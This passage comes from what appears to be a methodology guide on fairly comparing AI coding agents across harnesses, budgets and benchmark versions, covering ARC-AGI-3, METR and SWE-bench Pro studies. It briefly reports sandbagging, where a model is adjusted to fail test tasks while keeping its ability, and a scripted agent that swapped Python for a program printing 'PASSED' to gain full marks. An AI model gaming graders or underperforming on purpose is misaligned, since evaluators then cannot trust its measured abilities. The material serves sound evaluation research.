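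If a task is dropped for every agent, the agents are still compared on the same tasks, but the remaining tasks may be easier than the full set. The evaluator can check whether the lost trials could change which agent leads by counting them all as passes for one agent and failures for the other, and then the reverse. If the same agent leads both times, the lost trials can't have decided the ranking.

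Gringras publicly registered exclusion rules before collecting data, and these rules removed 2,696 responses. Most of the exclusions are uncontroversial, since 2,000 responses came from an older Gemini model used by mistake, 66 had the wrong prompt, and the judge failed on 5. The other 625 were empty, and 519 of those had reached the limit on output length. Liu and Han would have scored such responses as failures, so even a rule fixed in advance can exclude responses that another evaluator would count against the model.

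Preregistering an analysis doesn't fix a poor grader either. *The Double Measurement Confound* preregistered the prediction that faults which increase as the agent makes progress do more harm than constant faults of the same average intensity. Under the grader named in the plan, GPT-5 scored 1.1 points lower with increasing faults (p = 0.034), as predicted. The effect disappeared when the paper regraded the same trials by comparing their records with the correct ones.

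### Reading transcripts of surprising failures

A pass rate doesn't show why an agent failed, so it can hide faults that nobody anticipated. Gringras found a 48-point gap between conditions on a test of factual recall, then read the raw responses beside their scores and traced the gap to a bug in the program that extracted the answers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* likewise recommends reviewing transcripts for faulty tools and tasks as well as for cheating.

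A zero can reflect a failure at something other than the skill a task is meant to test. In 30 trials of the ComtradeBench task on removing duplicates, GPT-4o got a perfect score in 14 and zero in 16. The transcripts show that it began every trial by requesting page 0, although the pages are numbered from 1, and that the server rejected the request with a message marking the error as worth retrying. In the 14 successful trials, the model tried page 1 after a few rejections and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up, then submitted a correctly formatted file with no records and a log recording that it couldn't fetch the data. These failures were real, but they came from poor recovery after an error, which the server's message encouraged, rather than from an erratic ability to remove duplicates.

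Reading only surprising failures can introduce its own bias. An evaluator who expected agent A to win will look harder at A's failures, find more faults in the tests and excuse more of those failures. It is fairer to also read the same number of randomly chosen transcripts from each agent, including successes. If the evaluator finds a fault in a task or its grader, they should correct it for every agent, including in trials where the fault turned a failure into a pass.

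## What makes a comparison fair

Even when the tasks, workspaces and grading rules match, an evaluator has to decide which harness each model runs in and how large a budget it gets. Fairness can mean equal treatment, where every model runs in the same harness, or equal opportunity, where each model runs in the setup that suits it best. A single comparison often can't satisfy both.

### Equal treatment

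The case for a locked harness rests on three premises:

1. The evaluator wants to know which model is better, so only the models should differ.
2. If the harness, tasks and limits are the same, only the models and chance can cause a difference in scores.
3. A harness that nobody has tuned for a particular model favors none of them.

It follows that, chance aside, the model with the higher score is the better one.

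*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, gives another reason to avoid special harnesses. People can raise a model's score on these games by writing instructions into the harness or choosing its tools by hand, without making the model better at anything else. The official leaderboard therefore tries to discount such gains, so that scores reflect the model's ability rather than the work put into the harness.

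The third premise is the weakest, because a harness can favor one model without anyone intending it. A design choice such as OpenCode's handling of cut-off replies can hurt one model and leave another unaffected. Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the models they were built from varied far less.

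It is reasonable to expect a capable model to cope with an unfamiliar harness that supplies everything the task requires, so a low score there suggests a real weakness. But that weakness may not matter to people who will never use the model that way. One can still conclude that the winner is better in this harness, but that is a narrower claim than the argument was meant to support. Running every model in several shared harnesses supports a somewhat more general conclusion, provided the models rank in the same order in each.

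### Equal opportunity

The opposing argument is that a fair comparison should be a native-harness comparison, which runs each model in the harness its developer supplies or recommends. People mostly use models in products fitted to the model, and a poor setup hides part of what a model can do. Models also need different setups because their developers trained them with different tools and different ways of handling long conversations, and the developer usually knows best what its own model needs.

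The search for the best setup has no natural end, because a developer can always add another instruction, tool or retry, and a company with more engineers can add more of them. At the extreme, the harness contains the strategy for solving the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that an agent built for its public games could in principle score 100%. Developers also may not know the best setup for a given benchmark, since they tune their products for customers, whose work differs from the benchmark's tasks.

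Supporters can respond by limiting which setups are allowed. They might allow features that the developer offers to every customer but forbid anything written for the test, or they might allow every model the same amount of tuning. Either approach restores a form of equal treatment, since the models can use different harnesses but must follow the same rules about them.

### Ranking, buying and assessing danger

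To rank models, an evaluator has to test them all under at least one shared condition. Someone buying a finished product doesn't need a shared condition and cares only how well each product does their kind of work within their budget.

A third aim, specific to safety assessments, is to estimate the most a model could do. If a model fails a dangerous task only because of an awkward harness, someone else may fix the harness. In guidelines from March 2024, METR therefore recommends using the highest-performing version of the model and harness. It gives three reasons. People may modify a released or stolen model. Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while it keeps most of the underlying ability.

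The evaluator improves the setup on a set of development tasks and then runs a separate test set. How the evaluator treats a failure on the test set depends on its cause. If the harness cut off the instructions, or the model refused a task it could do, METR calls the failure spurious, and the evaluator may either fix the problem and rerun the task or count the task as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, the task still counts as a failure. Some failures reflect a trade-off, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. The evaluator can either fix these too or try to reduce them on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

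These corrections can only raise the score. METR treats a significantly lower score after exclusions and reruns as a sign of gaming. This approach is sensible when the danger is underestimating a model, but it would be a poor way to rank models, because the model whose failures were examined most closely would gain the most. METR also describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

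### How much a developer's own harness adds

If native harnesses made a large difference, the choice between the two ideals would usually decide the result. In February 2026 METR tested whether they do by measuring time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR normally uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Before every action, Triframe makes one model call for advice, several more to propose actions, and others to compare the proposals, then carries out only the highest-rated one.

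METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing ones for Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It changed the wrappers that connect the products to its test system so that they tell the agent how much of its token budget is left and retry requests that time out. METR then read transcripts from tasks on which a product had done much worse than the default harness. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because of an extra space or line break, so METR re-scored those runs.

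Neither product was significantly better than the harness it was compared with. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but could easily be due to chance.

METR looked for faults where the products had done badly, which should have helped them. Its choice of harnesses for the comparison may have put them at a disadvantage. Preliminary measurements suggest that, of METR's two harnesses, Opus does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger harness for its model.

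A shortage of tokens was another possible explanation. Opus had 8 million tokens per task in either harness, and its score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest why products might not do better on such tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to its last step, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Years of tuning for conversations with programmers may not help much on tasks where the agent works alone. METR concludes only that these products don't make a huge difference. It thinks better prompting could help them moderately, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

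Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared harnesses on tasks that the models are very unlikely to have seen in training. The suite has 179 tasks from four private codebases and 77 programming-contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs. Arjmandi first ran all 256 tasks in two native setups, Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK, then used a fixed rule to select 80 for the main study: all 24 on which the setups had disagreed, 28 that both had passed and 28 that both had failed. Tasks on which the setups had disagreed therefore make up 30% of the main study but only 9% of the suite.

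Each model attempted the 80 tasks twice in its native harness and twice in DeepAgents, a neutral harness that works with models from any provider.

| | Native (%) | Neutral (%) | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

On average, neither model clearly gained from its developer's harness, although the intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equal.

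The average for Opus combines opposite results on two kinds of task. The native harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. To test whether this split could be chance, Arjmandi kept each task's result and shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks. Shuffling rarely produced a split this large (p = 0.003). With GPT-5.5, both harnesses solved every contest problem and differed by only 1.6 points on the repository tasks.

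Arjmandi had planned to look for differences between kinds of task, but chose this division after seeing the results and so calls the pattern exploratory. Its significance also depends on how many tests the correction for multiple comparisons covers. The corrected p-value is 0.013 with four tests and 0.10 with the seven in an earlier version of the analysis.

If the harnesses' relative performance really does differ between repository tasks and short algorithm tasks, the average depends mostly on the mix of tasks. Repository tasks make up 76% of the main study and 70% of the full suite. With the same two effects, the full suite's mix would put the native harness 0.8 points ahead instead of 1.25 behind. A company that mainly repairs repositories should then choose a different harness from one that mainly needs short algorithms, and even a fair average wouldn't help either of them choose.

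### ARC-AGI-3 and a 30-point gap

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a harder case because the choice of ideal changes the score enormously. The player sees a grid, chooses actions and has to learn the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

In July 2026 the official ARC-AGI-3 harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol a record of its past moves and brief notes, but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarize long conversations. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that turning on both features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI did not change the games or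 advise the model on how to play them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to the article, the dispute is over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If it did, the models didn't have the same features, and the comparison was less fair than ARC Prize intended.

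ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores and total costs at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
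|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at the highest level to 81 at the second lowest. Effort hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it greatly in the standard harness, possibly because the model there has to work out more of the game again at each step.

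The gap was smaller for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November results of 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

The 70.3% measures how well the model learns these games when its only memory is what it decides to write down, in an interface that every provider's model can use. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to learn them under those conditions. The 100% measures how well the model learns the games with the memory that OpenAI designed for it. Developers building on OpenAI's interface can use that memory, so the 100% is closer to what they would get. It is also the relevant score for a safety assessment, because an evaluator who saw only the 70.3% would underestimate what the model can do.

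A ranking that mixes adapter scores with standard scores is unfair, because the models have neither the same setup nor equally suitable ones. Ranking by adapter score alone requires an adapter for every provider, and these scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best adapter score rose by 0.1 points, while the standard score rose by 7.6.

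Readers can easily confuse gains from the harness with gains from the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would change both the model and the harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now separates standard results from adapter results.

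The case also shows where one might limit equal opportunity. The adapter adds general memory but no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a workspace for running code, where the model wrote maze solvers and other programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

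### Equal in what?

After choosing the harnesses, the evaluator still has to set limits for the agents, and making one limit equal leaves others unequal. For example, an equal time limit gives more steps to a model with a fast server. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on chains of large programming requests and allows two to four hours for each request, however many tokens the agent uses. The other limits below come from studies described earlier.

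| Study | What it equalized | What it left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 300 steps per trial | Time limits, tokens per step, and calls by subagents, which don't count as steps |
| Vats and Golev | 900 seconds per trial | Turns, with a limit of 40 in two harnesses and none in OpenCode |
| Zeng and colleagues | Hours per request | Tokens and money |
| METR | Tokens per task for each model | Steps and money, and tokens between models (8 million for Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5) |
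| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 18,000 seconds of processor time for the agent's programs | The model's own tokens |

Even when every agent has the same time limit, the result of a comparison can depend on how unfinished runs are graded. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed. Opus 4.8 reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral harness but only once in the native one, and 11 of the 32 had already produced a correct patch. Under a rule in an early design document, timed-out runs would have counted as failures. That would have lowered the neutral harness's score from 50% to 43% and put the native harness almost 6 points ahead instead of 1.25 points behind.

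Equal steps don't mean equal tokens either, because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. If the first request has P tokens and each step adds g more, then n steps send a total of about

nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens, as long as the harness doesn't shorten the history. The preamble affects only the first term, while the second grows with the square of the number of steps.

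The lightest harness can therefore use the most tokens if it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code averaged 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent averaged 141. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to every later request, and the first request is as long as it was with another model, about 17,100 tokens in Claude Code and 1,400 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code would then send 4.5 million tokens and mini-SWE-agent 5.1 million. Liu and Han did find that mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two harnesses took about the same number of steps, so Claude Code used more tokens because its requests were longer.

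How much the choice of harness affects cost depends on the model. On the hardest tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode 36, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if it were real, each extra solution would have cost about 25 yuan. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more per trial than the cheapest.

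An equal money budget would have changed the GLM comparison, because OpenCode could have attempted every task three times for what Claude Code spent. The extra attempts would help a buyer who can tell which attempt succeeded.

Vats and Golev report a much larger range. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1,147,740 tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,142.

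The Goose figure is suspiciously low. At a pass rate of 48%, it comes to about 13,500 tokens per trial over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, which would have to cover the instructions, the tool definitions and the whole conversation so far. OpenCode's figure works out at about 26,000 per turn, which is normal for a coding agent. Goose may therefore report only part of what it sends, such as its last request. Vats and Golev say the ratio is safe because Goose does report a total, but they also list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more trustworthy because both report input, output and cached tokens. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other.

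Unequal turn limits don't explain the gap. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's trials exceeded the other harnesses' 40-turn limit, but OpenCode averaged at most about a fifth more turns than Goose.

### What caching does to a budget

Tokens also differ in price. Providers cache the processed text of recent requests and charge less when a new request begins with the same text. An agent resends its history at every step, so nearly all its input can qualify for the lower price. The vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for cached input, and the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3%. A step that resends 49,000 cached tokens and adds 1,000 new ones therefore costs as much as 15,063 uncached tokens from the first vendor and 2,617 from the second.

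A price change can mean that the same amount of money buys different numbers of tokens for two models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and that the price of cached input fell from $1.00 to $0.40. If 95% of an agent's input comes from the cache, the average price per million input tokens falls from $1.45 to $0.78, so the same input budget would let the newer model read nearly twice as much. A buyer would rightly count that as an advantage of the newer model, but someone studying how well the two models reason would want to remove it.

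The discount also depends on whether the harness and the provider's server work well together. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the same job, with the same model on the same server, had a projected cost of $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the difference tracked the share of input that came from the cache. Claude Code might cost far less on another server, so this comparison doesn't show what it costs in general. They also cite a study of twelve harness configurations in which accounting for the cache reversed several cost rankings.

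Harnesses differ in whether they include cached tokens in the number of input tokens. Arjmandi's program treated every harness's count as excluding them, so it added DeepAgents' cached tokens a second time. It recorded a conversation with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them read from or written to the cache, as having 1,950. The error affected the cost conclusions of the study's first version, which Arjmandi withdrew.

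After the correction, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the native one with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio is uncertain because 58 runs ended without a usage record, and it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 depending on which harness the missing spending belongs to. Arjmandi could detect the missing spending only by comparing the records with the Anthropic account balance. On the OpenAI account, where few records were missing, the corrected total came within 4% of actual spending.

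### Success as a curve over budget

An evaluator can run the agents with a generous limit, record how much of it each trial used, and plot the share of tasks that each agent completes within every smaller limit, instead of choosing a single cut-off. Suppose agent A passes 40% of tasks within 1 million tokens and 55% within 4 million, while agent B passes 48% and 50%. B leads by 8 points at the lower limit, and A leads by 5 at the higher one. With a single cut-off, the ranking would depend on which limit the evaluator chose.

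To check its token budget, METR plotted performance against tokens used, counting every unfinished run as a failure at each point. A curve that has flattened suggests that more tokens would add little. A sudden rise just before the limit suggests that agents were rushing to submit something and that the limit was too tight. The curve for Claude Code had not clearly flattened, so METR repeated the measurement for Claude Code with four times the budget.

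The curve only approximates what would happen under a tighter limit. An agent that knows it has 1 million tokens may plan differently from one that knows it has 8 million, and METR's agents received messages about how much they had left. Running a sample of tasks with a lower limit would show whether this matters. An agent may also produce correct work before its run is cut off. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs that reached the time limit had already produced a passing patch. Saving the code at intervals and grading each copy would produce a second curve showing correct work instead of completed runs.

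Plots of agent performance should show actual spending on the horizontal axis, not the effort setting meant to control it. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, which cost $38,166, and 62.7% at maximum effort, which cost $26,098. Plotting score against effort would lead readers to think, wrongly, that the higher score cost more.

The right unit for the axis depends on the reader. Vats and Golev recommend choosing a model and harness by pass rate within limits on tokens and waiting time. A company with an overnight queue may care only about dollars, while a programmer waiting for the result may care mostly about minutes.

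### Tuning effort

Setups can also differ in how much work went into them before the first scored trial. A developer may have tried hundreds of versions of a native harness, while an evaluator spent an afternoon connecting a rival's model. Published comparisons rarely disclose this effort, although it can affect the score as much as a token limit can. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have explicitly optimized Claude Code and Codex for their own models, and that it has not optimized ReAct or Triframe for any model family. It first developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general. METR's comparison therefore tested well-tuned products, in wrappers that METR itself describes as rough, against general harnesses that it knows thoroughly.

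An evaluator could set a tuning budget in hours, versions tried or money spent on trial runs, and each would be fair in a different way. Allowing ten hours per model favors a model that already suits the harness, because the evaluator can spend that time on refinements instead of repairs. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, the evaluator instead keeps tuning until they have dealt with the major causes of failure on the development tasks, or at least the top five. A model that needs more help then gets more time, which is closer to equal opportunity.

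Under either rule, the tuning must use tasks outside the test, as with prompt wording. If the score is much higher on the development tasks than on the test, the setup may fit those tasks too closely. METR suggests also testing a less tuned version to see whether the extra tuning has lowered the test score.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) equalized tuning without relying on human engineers. Each model wrote its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, starting from the same basic coding setup. It played five development games in that harness and revised the whole program twice. The researchers tested every version on twenty other games, which had no influence on the revisions. Across 27 such attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly the maximum.

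More tuning didn't reliably help. No model kept an earlier version when it revised its harness, even though a revision can make the harness worse. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked the saved version with the best score on the development games, the average gain on the test games rose to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. They devised this selection rule after the experiment, so the gain needs to be tested in a new experiment.

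The models had equal opportunities to tune, but the design also changed what the scores measured. A model that was good at the games could still score badly because it was poor at writing harnesses.

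## What makes a result reproducible, and what to report

Other people can check a published comparison of two agents by recomputing the scores from the evaluator's logs, rerunning the setup with the original files, rebuilding it from its written description, or testing the conclusion on new tasks or models. A result can pass one of these checks and fail another, so calling it "reproducible" means little without saying which checks it passed.

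Recomputing a result from published data takes very little effort and catches mistakes in the analysis. Anyone can confirm from the run scores Zhang and colleagues published that their ratio of harness variance to model variance is 8.7 in one run and 6.8 in the other. Others could run a paired test or count flips only if they also released the result of every task. If an evaluator also saves each agent's patch, others can repeat the grading. Dan and colleagues apply the saved patch to a fresh copy of the task image and run the tests there. The original SWE-bench Pro graded inside the agent's own sandbox, where a scripted agent that replaced Python with a program printing "PASSED" got full marks without fixing anything.

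A rerun reproduces a result if the difference it finds between the agents varies from the original difference by no more than chance allows. A rerun needs working scripts, which are often missing. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) cites a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run scripts for replicating their published results.

Rebuilding a comparison from its written description tests whether the description is complete. If a second team follows it and finds a different gap between the agents, and chance doesn't explain the change, some detail that the first team left out probably matters.

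A conclusion can also fail on new tasks or models even if every rerun reproduces the original numbers. Zhang and colleagues found more variance between harnesses than between models. Dan and colleagues found the opposite with other models, harnesses and tasks, though rerunning either study could still confirm its result.

The table shows which checks remain possible if the evaluator releases everything they are free to release.

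| Obstacle | Recompute | Rerun | Rebuild | Test elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (open-weight model, open harness, public tasks) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes | Only while the provider serves the same version | Same limit | Yes |
| Closed harness | Yes | Only while the old release still installs and works | Only the settings, not the harness | Yes |
| Private tasks | Scores, but usually not transcripts | Only by whoever holds the tasks | Only with substitute tasks | Yes |

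### How much a harness changes between releases

Identifying a harness requires its version number as well as its name. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted releases of five open-source harnesses up to February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, Codex 12 and Qwen Code 10. If OpenCode updated itself during a three-day evaluation, the trials could cover seven or eight versions.

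To test how these changes affect results, the researchers ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which they served from their own machine. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 trials in all.

The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (p = 0.23). The best release, at 39%, was one of the earliest. Token use rose (p < 0.0001) from about 391,000 per task over the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. This is an increase of about 70%, though Ben Sghaier and colleagues call it nearly double. They attribute it to an 8% larger first request and 18% more turns per trial.

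They also overstate their case when they argue that the two runs agree too closely for chance to explain the differences between releases. The runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, the average of two runs on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual span was 16 points, from 23% to 39%. Some releases probably did differ, but much of their order could be due to chance. The trend test could also miss a small improvement. Even if chance were the only source of scatter, the test would miss a steady gain of 4 points across the series about a fifth of the time.

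The evidence is stronger for token use, which a single release could change a great deal. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and had the same pass rate, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. It rewrote the search tools and changed how tool output was presented to the model. Both changes had passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software works but don't measure how many tokens an agent uses.

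### Pinning versions, and what it leaves loose

Pinning means fixing and recording the exact version of each component. Ben Sghaier and colleagues installed each release by its version number from npm, a public package registry. Evaluators who do this must also turn off automatic updates, because most command-line agents either update themselves or prompt the user to update. A pinned release can still be faulty, and the researchers left out version 0.0.11 because a bug had disabled many of its tools.

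A version number covers the harness's own code, but not programs the harness downloads later, as OpenCode does with ripgrep, or changes the evaluator makes. Starace used version 0.3.217 of Inspect with a local patch, because that version couldn't combine Gemini's own search with the other tools. Anyone who installed 0.3.217 without the patch would have a different setup under the same version number.

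Hosted models are harder to pin to a fixed version. Starace used dated names for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 because their undated names can later point to a newer version. The newer Claude models in the study have undated names that each refer to a fixed version. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no name more specific than its preview name, and Starace lists this as a risk to reproducibility.

A model's name doesn't specify how it is served. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, resulting in materially different capabilities. Evaluators should therefore record the provider as well as the model. Evaluators who serve an open-weight model themselves can test only models that fit on their hardware.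 Ben Sghaier and colleagues, for example, chose the largest Qwen model that fitted on their server.

A report should also state which version of the benchmark it used. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, and another group refined 102 tasks for its own edition. A "SWE-bench Pro score" from late 2026 could come from the original benchmark or either revision.

A comparison of two pinned harnesses also goes out of date. It covers the versions users could install the week of the test, and a harness with ten releases a week may soon behave differently. Before relying on an old result, a buyer could run a sample of the tasks on the current release of each harness.

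### Private tasks and public tasks

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but its tasks and solutions can end up in the training data of later models. Keeping the tasks private reduces that risk, but outsiders then have to trust that the evaluator's tasks are sound and its grading is correct. Several arrangements reduce this conflict, but none removes it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), proposes publishing some of the tasks and holding back the rest. If an evaluator splits the tasks at random and a model does much better on the public part, it has probably been exposed to those tasks. This check can miss small differences, because with 250 tasks in each part and a pass rate near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 9 points. The evaluator also has to hold back a large share, because developers can use the published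 tasks to generate similar ones for training.

Another remedy is for an independent body to keep the tasks and test other people's systems on request. Defense One (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a voluntary programme like this, giving models blind data to process. It begins with image analysis by vision-language models, so it doesn't yet help anyone comparing coding agents.

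An evaluator who keeps tasks private can still publish each trial's result under an arbitrary task number, which is enough for others to recompute the paired difference and its interval. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short code that changes if the files do, to prove later that nobody altered them. Full transcripts would reveal the tasks, so the evaluator could show them to a few trusted reviewers and release them publicly once the tasks are no longer in use.

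Tasks are also less private than they seem when the model is hosted, because every trial sends the task to the model's provider. The evaluator needs to know whether the provider keeps those requests and whether it may train on them.

### The harness card, layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, a form with seven layers. The middle column summarizes the minimum they would require teams to disclose. The last column lists details that have no explicit field on the card but have affected results or would be needed by a second team.

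| Layer | What the card covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time limits, maximum steps, how grading starts | Image digest, processors, guaranteed memory, kill limit |
| Tools | Tool list, style of descriptions, selection policy, error format, errors that trigger a retry | Exact text of the tool definitions |
| Context | Window cap, order of material, summaries, retrieval, memory, caching | System prompt, summary instructions, length limit on one reply |
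| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, rollback | Limits on total tokens and money |
| Observability | Logs, traces, checkpoints, whether others can audit failures | Where to obtain the logs |
| Verification | Output parser, self-checks, tests run, final patch validation | Version of the grader |
| Governance | Permissions, allowed and blocked actions, secrets, human approval | How often agents broke the rules |

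The card also has no explicit place for the harness's version, the model's exact version or the number of runs. Some of these omissions are reasonable in a form about harnesses, but readers then need a second form for the rest. In their experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues limited every model's replies to 4,096 tokens. They list that limit in a separate table of model settings, although a reply limit probably caused part of OpenCode's trouble with Qwen3.8-27B.

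Their filled-in card for the full harness is useful for spotting differences but not detailed enough to rebuild the harness. The entry for tools is "Task-relevant tools; minimal schema; structured errors", and two teams could build quite different tools from that description. A much longer specification in their appendix adds details such as how many old steps the harness keeps before summarizing. Publishing the code and one complete captured request would resolve most of the remaining ambiguity.

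Besides the card, Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in at least two harnesses. This needn't be expensive, since their own grid of 1,800 trials cost $216. Among the statistics they want evaluators to report is partial eta squared:

η² = interaction / (interaction + error)

Both terms are sums of squared deviations, and the error is the variation between runs of the same combination. η² is easy to misread because it depends on how much reruns vary. In their grid, the interaction accounts for about a tenth of the variance among the nine average scores, but η² calculated from the run scores is 0.92 because the paired runs are nearly identical. If reruns had flipped 13% of tasks, the same interaction would give an η² of about 0.36. They warn that η² is biased upward in small grids and recommend reporting it with an interval and a count of ranking reversals. Reporting the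 run scores is more useful, because readers can calculate all three from them.

### Official guidance and automatic logs

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, for both language models and agent systems. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

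The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on capability and says too little about reliability. The draft treats the number of trials per task mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas they would make repeated runs a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. They argue that two agents can both pass 70% of tasks, but a user can learn to avoid the tasks an agent fails only if it fails the same ones each time.

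The International Network, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, published its own guidance in July 2026. It advises evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any model used as a judge, and to record the model version, provider and settings, as well as the exact version of the evaluation code. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final, which shows how many attempts came before the published one. But the guidance does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers elsewhere for advice on harnesses and sandboxes, so an evaluator could follow all of it without reporting the sandbox's memory limit.

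ISED also calls for reporting conflicts of interest, another item the Harness Card lacks. Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer whose system they test. A harness maker may compare its own product with a rival's honestly, but readers should know who chose the tasks.

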